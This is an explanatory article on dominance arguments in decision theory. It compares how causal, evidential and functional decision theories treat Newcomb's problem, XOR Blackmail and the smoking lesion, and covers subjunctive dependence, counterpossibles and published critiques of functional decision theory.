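# Dominance principles in decision theories that evaluate policies

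## What is a dominance argument, and how does it bear on Newcomb's problem?

A dominance argument rejects an option because another does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. An agent can apply this rule without knowing any probabilities, and few people object to it at first. But the agent has to hold some features of the world fixed while comparing options, and decision theorists disagree about which. Causal decision theorists hold fixed everything that the agent's act cannot causally affect. Defenders of functional decision theory and related theories, who evaluate the output of a decision procedure or a whole plan of action instead of a single act, hold less fixed. Two theorists can therefore accept the same rule and the same table of payoffs but disagree about whether one option dominates another. Much of this debate goes back to Newcomb's problem, which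 the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent holds fixed while comparing acts; the states in a decision problem exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. An act together with a state yields an outcome, and a utility is a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's lights. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by the probability of the relevant state if the agent performs the act:

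EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

The sum runs over the states s, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s obtains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, "s if a" can be read in more than one way, and the two classical theories described below differ in which reading they use.

Option a statewise dominates option b if a does at least as well as b in every state and better in at least one. The dominance is strict if a does better in every state, and otherwise weak. Suppose two free tickets pay out on the same coin toss. Both pay $5 on heads, but on tails ticket a pays $3 and ticket b pays $2. Ticket a weakly dominates ticket b, and the dominance would be strict if a paid $6 on heads. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the weaker definition, in which switching from b to a is sometimes better and never worse when the rest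 of the world's state is held constant.

The link with expected utility is short. If every state has the same probability whichever act the agent performs, then

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

When a dominates b, no term in this sum is negative, so a's expected utility is at least as high as b's, whatever the probabilities are. If the dominance is only weak, a's expected utility is strictly higher only when some state in which a does better has a probability above zero. A dominance argument therefore lets an agent choose without considering the probabilities. But the formula uses P(s) where the definition of expected utility used P(s if a), so the argument works only if that substitution is justified.

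### When the act changes the odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. To see how badly this reasoning can go, suppose that passing has a value of 100 and studying has a value of −10.

| | Pass | Fail |
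|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 |
| Do not study | 100 | 0 |

Not studying does better by 10 in each column, so it strictly dominates studying. But suppose studying raises the student's chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, while not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. Studying has the higher expected value even though it is dominated.

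Splitting the difference between two acts into two sums shows where the student went wrong:

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(s if b) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] + Σ [P(s if a) − P(s if b)] × u(a, s)

The first sum is what the agent gains by switching from b to a if the chances stay the same. The second is what the agent gains or loses because the chances change. Let a be not studying and b studying. The first sum is +10, the effort saved. The second is (0.2 − 0.9) × 100 = −70, the loss from a lower chance of passing. The total is −60, the difference between 20 and 80. The student counted only the first sum. His argument would be sound if studying made no difference to whether he passed. With these payoffs, studying is worth the effort whenever it raises the chance of passing by more than 0.1.

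The statistician Leonard Savage left this condition unstated in 1954 when he introduced the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to dominance. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, recounts Savage's example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win the next presidential election, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys without knowing the winner. Savage wrote that he knew of no other such principle that "finds such ready acceptance". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey then changed the election to one for mayor and supposed that the purchase would help the Democratic candidate. If the businessman expects this candidate to be a disaster for the city, buying may be a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but a terrible one before it. Savage's own example avoids this problem only because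 it is implausible that one property deal could swing a presidential election. Jeffrey concluded in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982) that such principles are acceptable only with a suitable qualification, which Pearl reports is that the states must be independent of the acts.

The dependence is sometimes harder to see than it is in the exam. Pearl discusses a guessing game that the mathematician Colin Blyth devised. A player bets that a randomly drawn person has some property, and may choose only whether to draw from people with a certain trait or from people without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that among city-dwellers the bet wins 80% of the time for people with the trait and 90% for people without it, and among country-dwellers 20% and 30%. Drawing from people without the trait looks better either way. But suppose also that nine in ten people with the trait live in the city, while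 only one in ten of the others do. Then drawing from people with the trait wins 74% of the time, and drawing from the others wins 36%. The choice of group changes the chance of drawing a city-dweller, so the player may not treat "city" and "country" as fixed states when comparing the two options.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which it is much less clear whether the independence condition holds. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in box B if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this. With dollars standing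 in for utility, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Box B is full (forecast: one-boxing) | Box B is empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's 1969 essay presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles of choice, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. He restated both arguments five years later in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Gardner devoted to Nozick's comments on readers' letters. The dominance argument is that the million is already in box B or it is not, and the agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more either way. The expected-utility argument is that an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly find box B empty, because the predictor will have foreseen the choice, while an agent who takes only box B will almost certainly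 find the million there. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only box B and 37 favoured taking both; the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up. Many of the one-boxers read the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this too simple, because someone who accepts the argument fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. The physicist Mohan Kalelkar suggested in another letter that box B might have no definite contents until somebody opens it, much as an electron in the two-slit experiment takes no definite path. Nozick answered with a variant in which box B has a transparent far side and someone has been looking in through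 it for a week. This does not seem to change the choice the agent faces, and it leaves no doubt that the contents are settled.

A more serious difficulty is that the dominance depends on how one describes the states. The table above divides the possibilities by what is in box B. Nozick also drew up a table that divides them by whether the predictor got it right:

| | The forecast is correct | The forecast is wrong |
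|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four payoffs are the same, but now neither act dominates the other. So an agent cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether two-boxing dominates. The agent needs a reason to prefer one list of states to the other, and the obvious candidate is the independence condition from the exam example.

### Probabilistic and causal independence

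Many of the letter-writers thought that a dominance argument works only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. This means that learning what the agent did would leave the probability of each state unchanged, so that P(s | a) = P(s | b), where P(s | a) is the probability of state s given act a. Whether box B is full depends strongly on the act in this sense. Whether the forecast is correct may well be independent of it, since the predictor can be equally good at spotting one-boxers and two-boxers. In that case, only the table whose states are "correct" and "incorrect" meets the condition. Neither act dominates in that table, so on this view the argument for two-boxing fails.

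Nozick formulated this rule in his original essay but rejected it because of a case about an inherited disease, which he repeated for Gardner's readers. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene that causes a painful death in one's mid-thirties, or T, who did not. If S was his father, the man has certainly inherited the gene, which also brings a tendency to behave like a scholar. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball. The man's choice does not affect who his father was, so choosing baseball would give him more favourable evidence about his health without changing his health.

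The states in this case are not probabilistically independent of the acts, yet the dominance argument for graduate school looks sound. Nozick concluded that whether dominance applies depends on whether the acts influence the states, not on whether they affect our judgements about which state obtains. He also asked how anyone who rejects dominance in Newcomb's problem could distinguish it from cases like this one. But he acknowledged that whatever makes Newcomb's problem hard and this case easy might also be a reason to decide them differently, and that anyone who draws the parallel needs to explain why it is not.

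Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the idea into a theory in 1978, and Pearl credits them with first separating causal from merely statistical dependence in this setting. States are causally independent of the acts when performing one act instead of another would make no difference to which state obtains. Pearl writes the condition as P(s | do(a)) = P(s | do(b)), where "do" marks the probability of s if the agent brings a about, as distinct from the probability of s once we learn that a happened. In the exam both sorts of independence fail, because studying is evidence of passing and also a cause of it. In Newcomb's problem they come apart:

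P(full | one-box) = 0.99 and P(full | two-box) = 0.01

P(full | do(one-box)) = P(full | do(two-box))

Each condition selects a different one of Nozick's tables. The contents of box B are causally independent of the choice but probabilistically dependent on it. The correctness of the forecast is probabilistically independent of the choice but causally dependent on it, because the forecast has already been made and an agent who took both boxes instead of one would turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. Requiring causal independence therefore means using the first table, where two-boxing dominates. From here on, *causal dominance* means statewise dominance between acts when the states are causally independent of them.

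### The evidential and causal verdicts

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed. It reads "s if a" as ordinary conditional probability, so for a 99% predictor the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The evidential agent takes one box. (In their version of this calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000, but they give the correct $990,000 for the same probabilities two pages later.) The verdict holds even if the predictor is much less accurate. If the accuracy is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so one-boxing is worth more whenever q exceeds 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents also worked out this threshold.

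Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The predictor has finished, so the causal agent gives box B some probability p of being full and keeps p the same for both acts:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the probability p that box B is full, so the causal agent takes both boxes without needing to know p.

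The two theories disagree about the second of the two sums used to explain the student's mistake. Both count the first sum, which is the $1,000 gained by switching from one box to two with the probabilities held fixed. In evidential decision theory, the switch also lowers the probability that box B is full from 0.99 to 0.01, which costs $980,000 in expected value, for a net loss of $979,000. In causal decision theory, the switch leaves that probability unchanged, so the second sum is zero. A causal decision theorist agrees that the student should study, because studying causes passing, but denies that the agent's choice affects what is in box B.

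Gibbard and Harper called the evidential quantity value, a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be, and the causal quantity utility, a measure of how well the act serves the agent's goals. They calculated utility using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take both boxes, box B would be full". Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that conditionals of this kind sometimes fail to track the relevant causal relations. David Lewis's 1981 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, does without them and puts the causal facts into the states themselves. Each state is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the present act. Since the agent cannot influence which account is true, Lewis weights them by plain probabilities P(s), as the short proof about dominance required. An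 act that does better than another under every account must therefore also have the higher expected utility, so causal dominance follows from Lewis's theory and needs no separate defence.

Some people think the causal verdict becomes untenable when the predictor is certain to be right, because the choice then seems to be between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Howard Sobel, gives the causal reply that a one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes, because the million was already there. This reply relies on a claim about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently and the contents of box B had stayed the same. An opponent who denies that the agent may hold those contents fixed will not accept this reply, or the dominance argument when the predictor is imperfect.

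Evidential decision theorists have a reply to the disease case. The man can notice his preference for the academic life before he decides anything, and that preference may already give him all the evidence about the gene that his choice would. If so, choosing graduate school is no further evidence that he has it. Ellery Eells developed a defence of EDT along these lines, usually called the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who wants to ignore the gene but take only one box in Newcomb's problem needs some other account of how a gene differs from a predictor.

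Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, attempts to give such an account. An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that has the best expected results, counting everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if the sum 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, both displays would be different. Two things are related by what they call *subjunctive dependence* when both depend on the same function and so would differ if its output differed, whether or not they are causally linked. A forecast based on a good model of the agent's reasoning depends on her procedure in this way and a gene does not, so the FDT agent takes one box and goes to graduate school. FDT also has its own dominance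 principle. In the form of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent selects a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. In the standard Newcomb problem she sees nothing informative before choosing, so a policy is just a single act. If box B were transparent, she might see it full or empty and could take one box or both in either case, so she would have four policies to compare, including "take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty".

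## How does functional decision theory define dominance?

Under functional decision theory, an agent should still reject a dominated option, but when she checks for dominance she may hold fixed only what would stay the same if her decision procedure had a different output. In Newcomb's problem, this means she cannot hold the contents of box B fixed. The resulting principle is easy to prove, but it does not recommend one-boxing in the standard problem, and an agent can apply it only if she can tell what depends on her procedure's output.

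### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators that agree because both compute the same function. Someone who sees one give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that the other does too, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit one of the circuits.

Two calculators would agree even without a shared history, for example if humans built one and aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves built the other on the opposite side of the universe. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one instead. Ordinary causal dependence does count as subjunctive dependence, since a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written a different number if it had shown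 a different number. An FDT agent therefore lets everything vary that a CDT agent does, and some other things too.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles the distant calculator to the extent that she models the agent well. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the model's output always matches the agent's act. Errors in the model weaken the link but do not remove it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that the predictor does not need to run a copy of the agent. Their example is Death, who tries to be in the same city as his victim on a given day and might look up the victim's whereabouts in an appointment book. They say that if the book is reliable, its entry depends on the victim's procedure, since the book lists Damascus only because the procedure's output is to stay there.

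### Intervening on the output

Both theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, and both calculate it by intervening on one variable in a model of the world. To intervene on a variable, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains, the modeller deletes the equation that normally determines it and sets it to a constant in all the other equations. Whatever lies downstream changes accordingly, and everything else keeps its old value. CDT and FDT differ over which variable to set. In slightly simplified notation, Levinstein and Soares give these formulas:

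CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(output = a)) × u(a, s)

The output is whatever the agent's decision procedure returns, given the information she has. Levinstein and Soares condense the difference into a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." (The theories also treat observations differently, which matters once the agent sees something informative before she chooses.)

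In the causal model of Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the act to box B, so setting the act leaves the probability that the box is full at p. In the functional model, arrows lead from the procedure's output to both the act and the forecast, and from the forecast to the box. The probability that box B is full is 0.99 when the output is set to one-boxing and 0.01 when it is set to two-boxing. The expected utilities are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures that an evidential decision theorist gets from conditional probabilities.

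One objection is that an FDT agent who knows all this will be 99% sure that box B is full, so she should take the other box as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to consider two-boxing, she has to suppose that her procedure's output is two-boxing, and on that supposition box B is probably empty. She supposes this without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

### The definition and a proof

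In a passage titled "An Aside on Dominance", Yudkowsky and Soares say that action a dominates action b if, "holding constant all relevant subjunctive dependencies", switching the output from b to a is sometimes better and never worse. They add, without proof, that FDT agents never take a dominated action. Their wording leaves it unclear what the states are, but the formula for FDT suggests a version precise enough to prove. From here on, option a *functionally dominates* option b if there is a list of states that do not subjunctively depend on the procedure's output, and a does at least as well as b in every state and better in at least one.

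If the states do not depend on the output, then P(s | do(output = a)) = P(s | do(output = b)) for every state s, and we can write P(s) for both. As in the general proof about dominance, the expected utility of a minus that of b is a sum with no negative terms. An FDT agent will therefore never choose b if the dominance is strict, or if it is weak and she gives positive probability to a state in which a does better. If she gives every such state a probability of zero, the two options tie and she may choose either.

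The proof also removes a difficulty that Nozick raised with two tables for Newcomb's problem, which used different lists of states so that two-boxing was dominant in one table but not in the other. Two lists that both meet the functional condition cannot make opposite options strictly dominant, because each option would then have a higher expected utility than the other. An agent can therefore rely on any dominance she finds with a list that meets the condition. If she finds none, she has learnt nothing about which option is better.

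Levinstein and Soares apply the principle to a case they call XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying would mean that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But whether the house has termites does not depend on the output of the owner's decision procedure, so "termites" and "no termites" can serve as states, and Levinstein and Soares conclude that not paying dominates.

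Their calculation subtracts $1,000 for paying in both states. But under the rules of the story, an owner who is disposed to pay gets no letter if her house has termites, so termites cost her $1,000,000 whether she is disposed to pay or to refuse. Refusing is better only if the house has no termites, so it only weakly dominates paying. It still has the higher expected utility as long as the owner thinks the house might not have termites.

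### Newcomb's problem again

The states "full" and "empty" do not meet the functional condition, because the forecast depends on the procedure. But "right" and "wrong", the states in Nozick's second table, do meet it in Yudkowsky and Soares's own model of the problem. The model's only uncertain elements are the agent's act and whether the predictor is accurate, and the predictor is accurate with probability 0.99 whatever the agent does. One-boxing pays more if the predictor is right and two-boxing pays more if she is wrong, so neither option functionally dominates the other.

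One-boxing dominates for an FDT agent only if the predictor cannot err, because the comparison is then between $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. If the predictor can err, she has only an expected-utility argument for one-boxing, so she needs probabilities. She takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for an evidential decision theorist. A causal decision theorist does not need to know the predictor's accuracy, because she has a dominance argument for two-boxing.

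A fuller list of states shows where each side's table comes from. Levinstein and Soares define a dependency hypothesis as a statement of what would be true for each possible output of the procedure. Lewis's version of causal decision theory similarly takes the states to be full accounts of what depends causally on the act. There are four dependency hypotheses for box B.

| How box B depends on the choice | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
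|---|---|---|
| Full either way | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty either way | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if the choice is one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only if the choice is two-boxing | $0 | $1,001,000 |

A causal decision theorist admits only the top two rows, since the choice has no causal influence on the box, and two-boxing is better in both. Yudkowsky and Soares's model admits only the bottom two, where the predictor is either right whatever the agent chooses or wrong whatever she chooses. A less certain agent might give some probability to all four rows. If she rules out the last row, where the predictor is always wrong, one-boxing gains her $999,000 if the box's contents depend on her choice and costs her $1,000 if they don't. She should then take one box if she thinks the probability that they depend on her choice is greater than one in a thousand. But two-boxing still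 does better in some rows, so she has no dominance argument for one-boxing unless she is certain of the third.

Causal decision theorists object that "right" and "wrong" are not proper states, because the agent's choice settles whether the forecast is right. If box B is already full, then to hold "right" fixed while she considers switching from one box to two, she has to imagine that the money was never there. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar point by appeal to ordinary English in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines that the box is empty and that nothing the agent can do will affect its contents. It is then natural to say that if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. Schwarz allows that if the predictor is very reliable, there may also be a "backtracking" reading, on which she would get the million because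 the predictor would have foreseen her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the causalist's comparison is the defective one. They say that changing the act while holding the forecast and the decision function fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 although 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. Schwarz recommends that they stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and speak only about what would happen if FDT had a different output. This seems right, and it removes the apparent contradiction. It can be true both that an agent facing a full box would get $1,001,000 if she took both boxes and that the box would probably be empty if her procedure's output were two-boxing. The causalist's objection shows that "right" and "wrong" can serve as states only for someone who has already decided to compare outputs instead of acts, but not that the functional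 principle is incoherent.

### Two meanings of "dominates"

Yudkowsky and Soares define functional dominance as being sometimes better and never worse, then apply it to Newcomb's problem. They write that if we hold constant the fact that the forecast almost always matches the act, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. With a 99% predictor, this is true on average but not in every state, because the switch gains her $1,001,000 if the predictor is wrong. The example therefore does not fit their definition.

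A few lines later, Yudkowsky and Soares openly change the definition. They claim that every method of constructing hypothetical scenarios has its own notion of dominance. For example, they let "a dominates b" mean that a has the higher expected utility conditional on its being performed, and they apply this to the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it, while only 1% of other people get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and staying free of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares model the case by renaming the variables in their model of Newcomb's problem, so refraining has a conditional expected utility of $990,000 and smoking has one of $11,000. They say that refraining therefore "dominates" in the evidential sense, although smoking is $1,000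 better for the agent whether or not the agent has cancer.

One option dominates another in the statewise sense only if it does no worse in any state, but it dominates in the expected-value sense whenever the theory ranks it higher. In the expected-value sense, "agents who follow this theory never choose dominated options" means only that they choose what the theory ranks highest. Any theory that ranks options, even a bad one, has a principle like that.

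Evidential decision theory has its own statewise dominance principle, which requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act. "Cancer" and "no cancer" don't qualify, because smoking is evidence of cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, whether the usual correlation holds in the agent's case is independent of what she does. If it holds, refraining is worth $1,000,000 and smoking $1,000. If it fails, refraining is worth nothing and smoking $1,001,000. Neither option dominates, so the principle does not favour refraining.

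So every expected-utility theory also has its own notion of statewise dominance, because the proof requires only that the probabilities of the states stay the same under the kind of supposition the theory uses. In Newcomb's problem, however, only the causal principle favours an option, which is two-boxing. The other two principles favour neither option. This matters for whether causal dominance could be a neutral test of decision theories, because an opponent who appeals to a rival dominance principle needs one that applies to the case.

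### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

The functional principle needs an account of what would be different if the output were different, which the theory does not fully provide. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function. If it returns "one-box" for certain inputs, it is logically impossible for it to return "two-box" for the same inputs. The FDT agent therefore has to evaluate a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula avoids the problem by assuming a graph that shows how changing a logical variable affects everything else, but they do not say how to construct the graph. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the lack of any method for detecting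 such dependencies from raw data the biggest open problem in FDT.

They regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't need a complete theory of such reasoning, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her own procedure had a different output.

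Schwarz is less optimistic. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. FDT agents who reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square. No state would then be independent of the output. Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities under an impossible supposition still obey the laws of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, and some of those certainties entail that the supposition is false. If the probabilities broke these laws, the proof about dominance would also fail, since it assumed an ordinary probability distribution over the states.

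Replacing the counterfactual with a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" clause is false, could make an option seem dominated merely because the agent was sure she would not choose it. If she is certain that she will take one box, she can infer that if she takes two, something terrible will happen. She can also infer every other conditional with the same "if" clause. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes how such "spurious counterfactuals" can lead an agent to do whatever she was already sure she would do.

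Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents do not need counterpossibles. If the winning number in a lottery is 23 and someone says "if the winning number had been even, I would have won", we can imagine that a different number won without supposing that 23 is even. In the same way, "if my procedure had recommended two-boxing" can mean that the agent had a different procedure, which is possible. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks that this reading is enough to give FDT's usual verdicts, and that it suits most people because they do not know exactly which procedure they follow. The impossible reading becomes relevant when an agent is certain of her procedure and would remain certain whatever it recommended. This might be true of a committed decision theorist, or of an artificial agent with access to its own source code,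 the kind of agent FDT was first developed for.

The possible reading may also change what depends on the output. If the agent had had a different procedure, a predictor who studied her would have studied that one instead, so the forecast still varies. But if humans had built their calculator differently, the calculator that aliens built at the other end of the universe would have been the same. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point against a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They say she must also imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the new one. Without that addition, fewer things depend on the output and more things can serve as states.

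For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about probability by distinguishing the agent's language from the theorist's. An agent who supposes a contradiction can use "not" and "and" in an unusual way. The theorist describing her probabilities still uses these words classically, and the laws of probability hold in the theorist's language. This suggests that agents might evaluate a counterpossible by considering other interpretations of its words. Kocurek acknowledges that this theory is incomplete, because there are far too many interpretations and people somehow consider only a few reasonable ones. Logicians are still working on counterpossibles, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

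### Which forecasts depend on the agent?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that without such an account nobody can say what FDT recommends even in Newcomb's problem. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a predictor who knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Because this predictor does not model anyone's decision procedure, the contents of box B do not depend on the agent's output on the most natural interpretation of FDT. "Full" and "empty" can then serve as states, and two-boxing functionally dominates. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people also do not model their decision procedures. If so, an FDT agent takes both boxes in most versions of the problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting the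 theory.

Levinstein and Soares accept this kind of verdict. In their example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. The FDT agent then takes both boxes too. In reply to a similar suggestion, MacAskill says that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But the usual argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer, and here that is only because fewer of them have blue eyes. Every blue-eyed person finds box B empty whatever her decision procedure outputs, so blue-eyed one-boxers get nothing and blue-eyed two-boxers get $1,000.

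Other predictors are harder to classify. MacAskill mentions one who knows how the agent has acted in the past. Those acts were outputs of the same procedure for different problems, and Schwarz asks whether someone who supposes that FDT has a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. Even nationality might not be a clear case. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, who works on related decision theories, imagines that a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that this has something to do with why they take both boxes. If one of these readers supposes that she takes one box, perhaps she should suppose that they all do. The Scots' record would then differ slightly, though probably not enough to change the forecast.

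Some cases don't specify whether a fact depends on the agent's decision procedure. In Andy Egan's psychopath button problem, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares prefer to treat being a psychopath as a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, in which case it depends on the agent's procedure and she cannot hold it fixed. They say it could also be treated as a condition that bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her behaviour directly, in which case she can hold it fixed. A similar question arises in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which includes a smoking lesion that affects which decision rule a person uses among the realistic problems that any viable decision theory should handle. Levinstein and Soares point out in a similar case that a lesion can alter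 which mathematical function an agent follows, but not the output of a fixed function. An FDT agent cannot evaluate her options until someone specifies how the lesion alters which function she follows.

### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

MacAskill has two further objections to the idea that a forecast either depends on the agent's procedure or does not. Suppose some physical condition, like the lesion, disposes people to take one box and also causes money to be in box B. An FDT agent regards this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose the condition works through a second person, who examines the agent for it and puts the money in the box if she finds it. She is a predictor, so presumably the FDT agent should take one box. But MacAskill sees no reason why this detail should matter so much. We can imagine a long series of cases between these two in which the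 second person understands less and less of what she is doing, and somewhere in the series a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

Demski answers that every theory of this kind has such thresholds. An agent who maximises expected utility switches options when the value of one exceeds that of another, and a causal decision theorist may switch when a small change makes one causal structure more probable than another. This answer assumes that there is a fact about whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure. It is a good answer if there is such a fact and she is merely uncertain about it. In the four-row table, as she gradually raises the probability of the third row, her choice changes at about one in a thousand. She loses her dominance argument for two-boxing sooner, as soon as she considers the third row possible at all.

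MacAskill argues that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours would not, and omits it where ours would show one. If the sign means what it means to us, this calculator works out the sum and then negates the answer, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If the sign has the opposite meaning in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm. On this view, whether an FDT agent should take one box or both depends on how we interpret what happens inside the predictor.

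The calculator example is weaker than the general point behind it. On either interpretation, the foreign calculator would show something different if 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, and subjunctive dependence requires only that. But MacAskill expects the same problem to arise for any account of when one process depends on another's algorithm, because most accounts of physical computation allow a single process to run very many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's procedure, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence, which he describes as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

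He also replies that an agent can treat these dependencies as part of her subjective picture of the world, as Bayesians already treat probabilities, and that other parts of philosophy need facts about computation too. For example, if whether an organism suffers depends on what its brain computes, there must be a fact about what it computes. Demski concedes that the difficulty of specifying logical counterfactuals would seem damning if another approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. Causal decision theory also takes its graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, however, that Pearl has shown how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Demski suspects that logical structure may sometimes be easier to learn than causal structure. A robot that repeatedly plays a game against an exact copy of itself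 might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy's moves than that the two programs are running on separate computers.

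## Where do causal and functional dominance disagree?

Causal and functional dominance usually agree, even for an agent who knows exactly what depends on her decision procedure. They can disagree only when her procedure's output affects something by a route other than the causal effects of her act. In the standard examples, that route is a forecast of what she will do or another agent who reasons as she does.

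### When the two principles must agree

Consider someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. If nobody has predicted her decision and no copy of her is making it elsewhere, her procedure's output matters only because it leads her to take the umbrella or leave it. To suppose that the output were different is then the same as supposing that she acted differently. For every state s and act a,

P(s | do(output = a)) = P(s | do(act = a))

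A list of states then meets the causal independence condition exactly when it meets the functional one. If the agent also reliably follows her procedure, an option dominates causally exactly when it dominates functionally.

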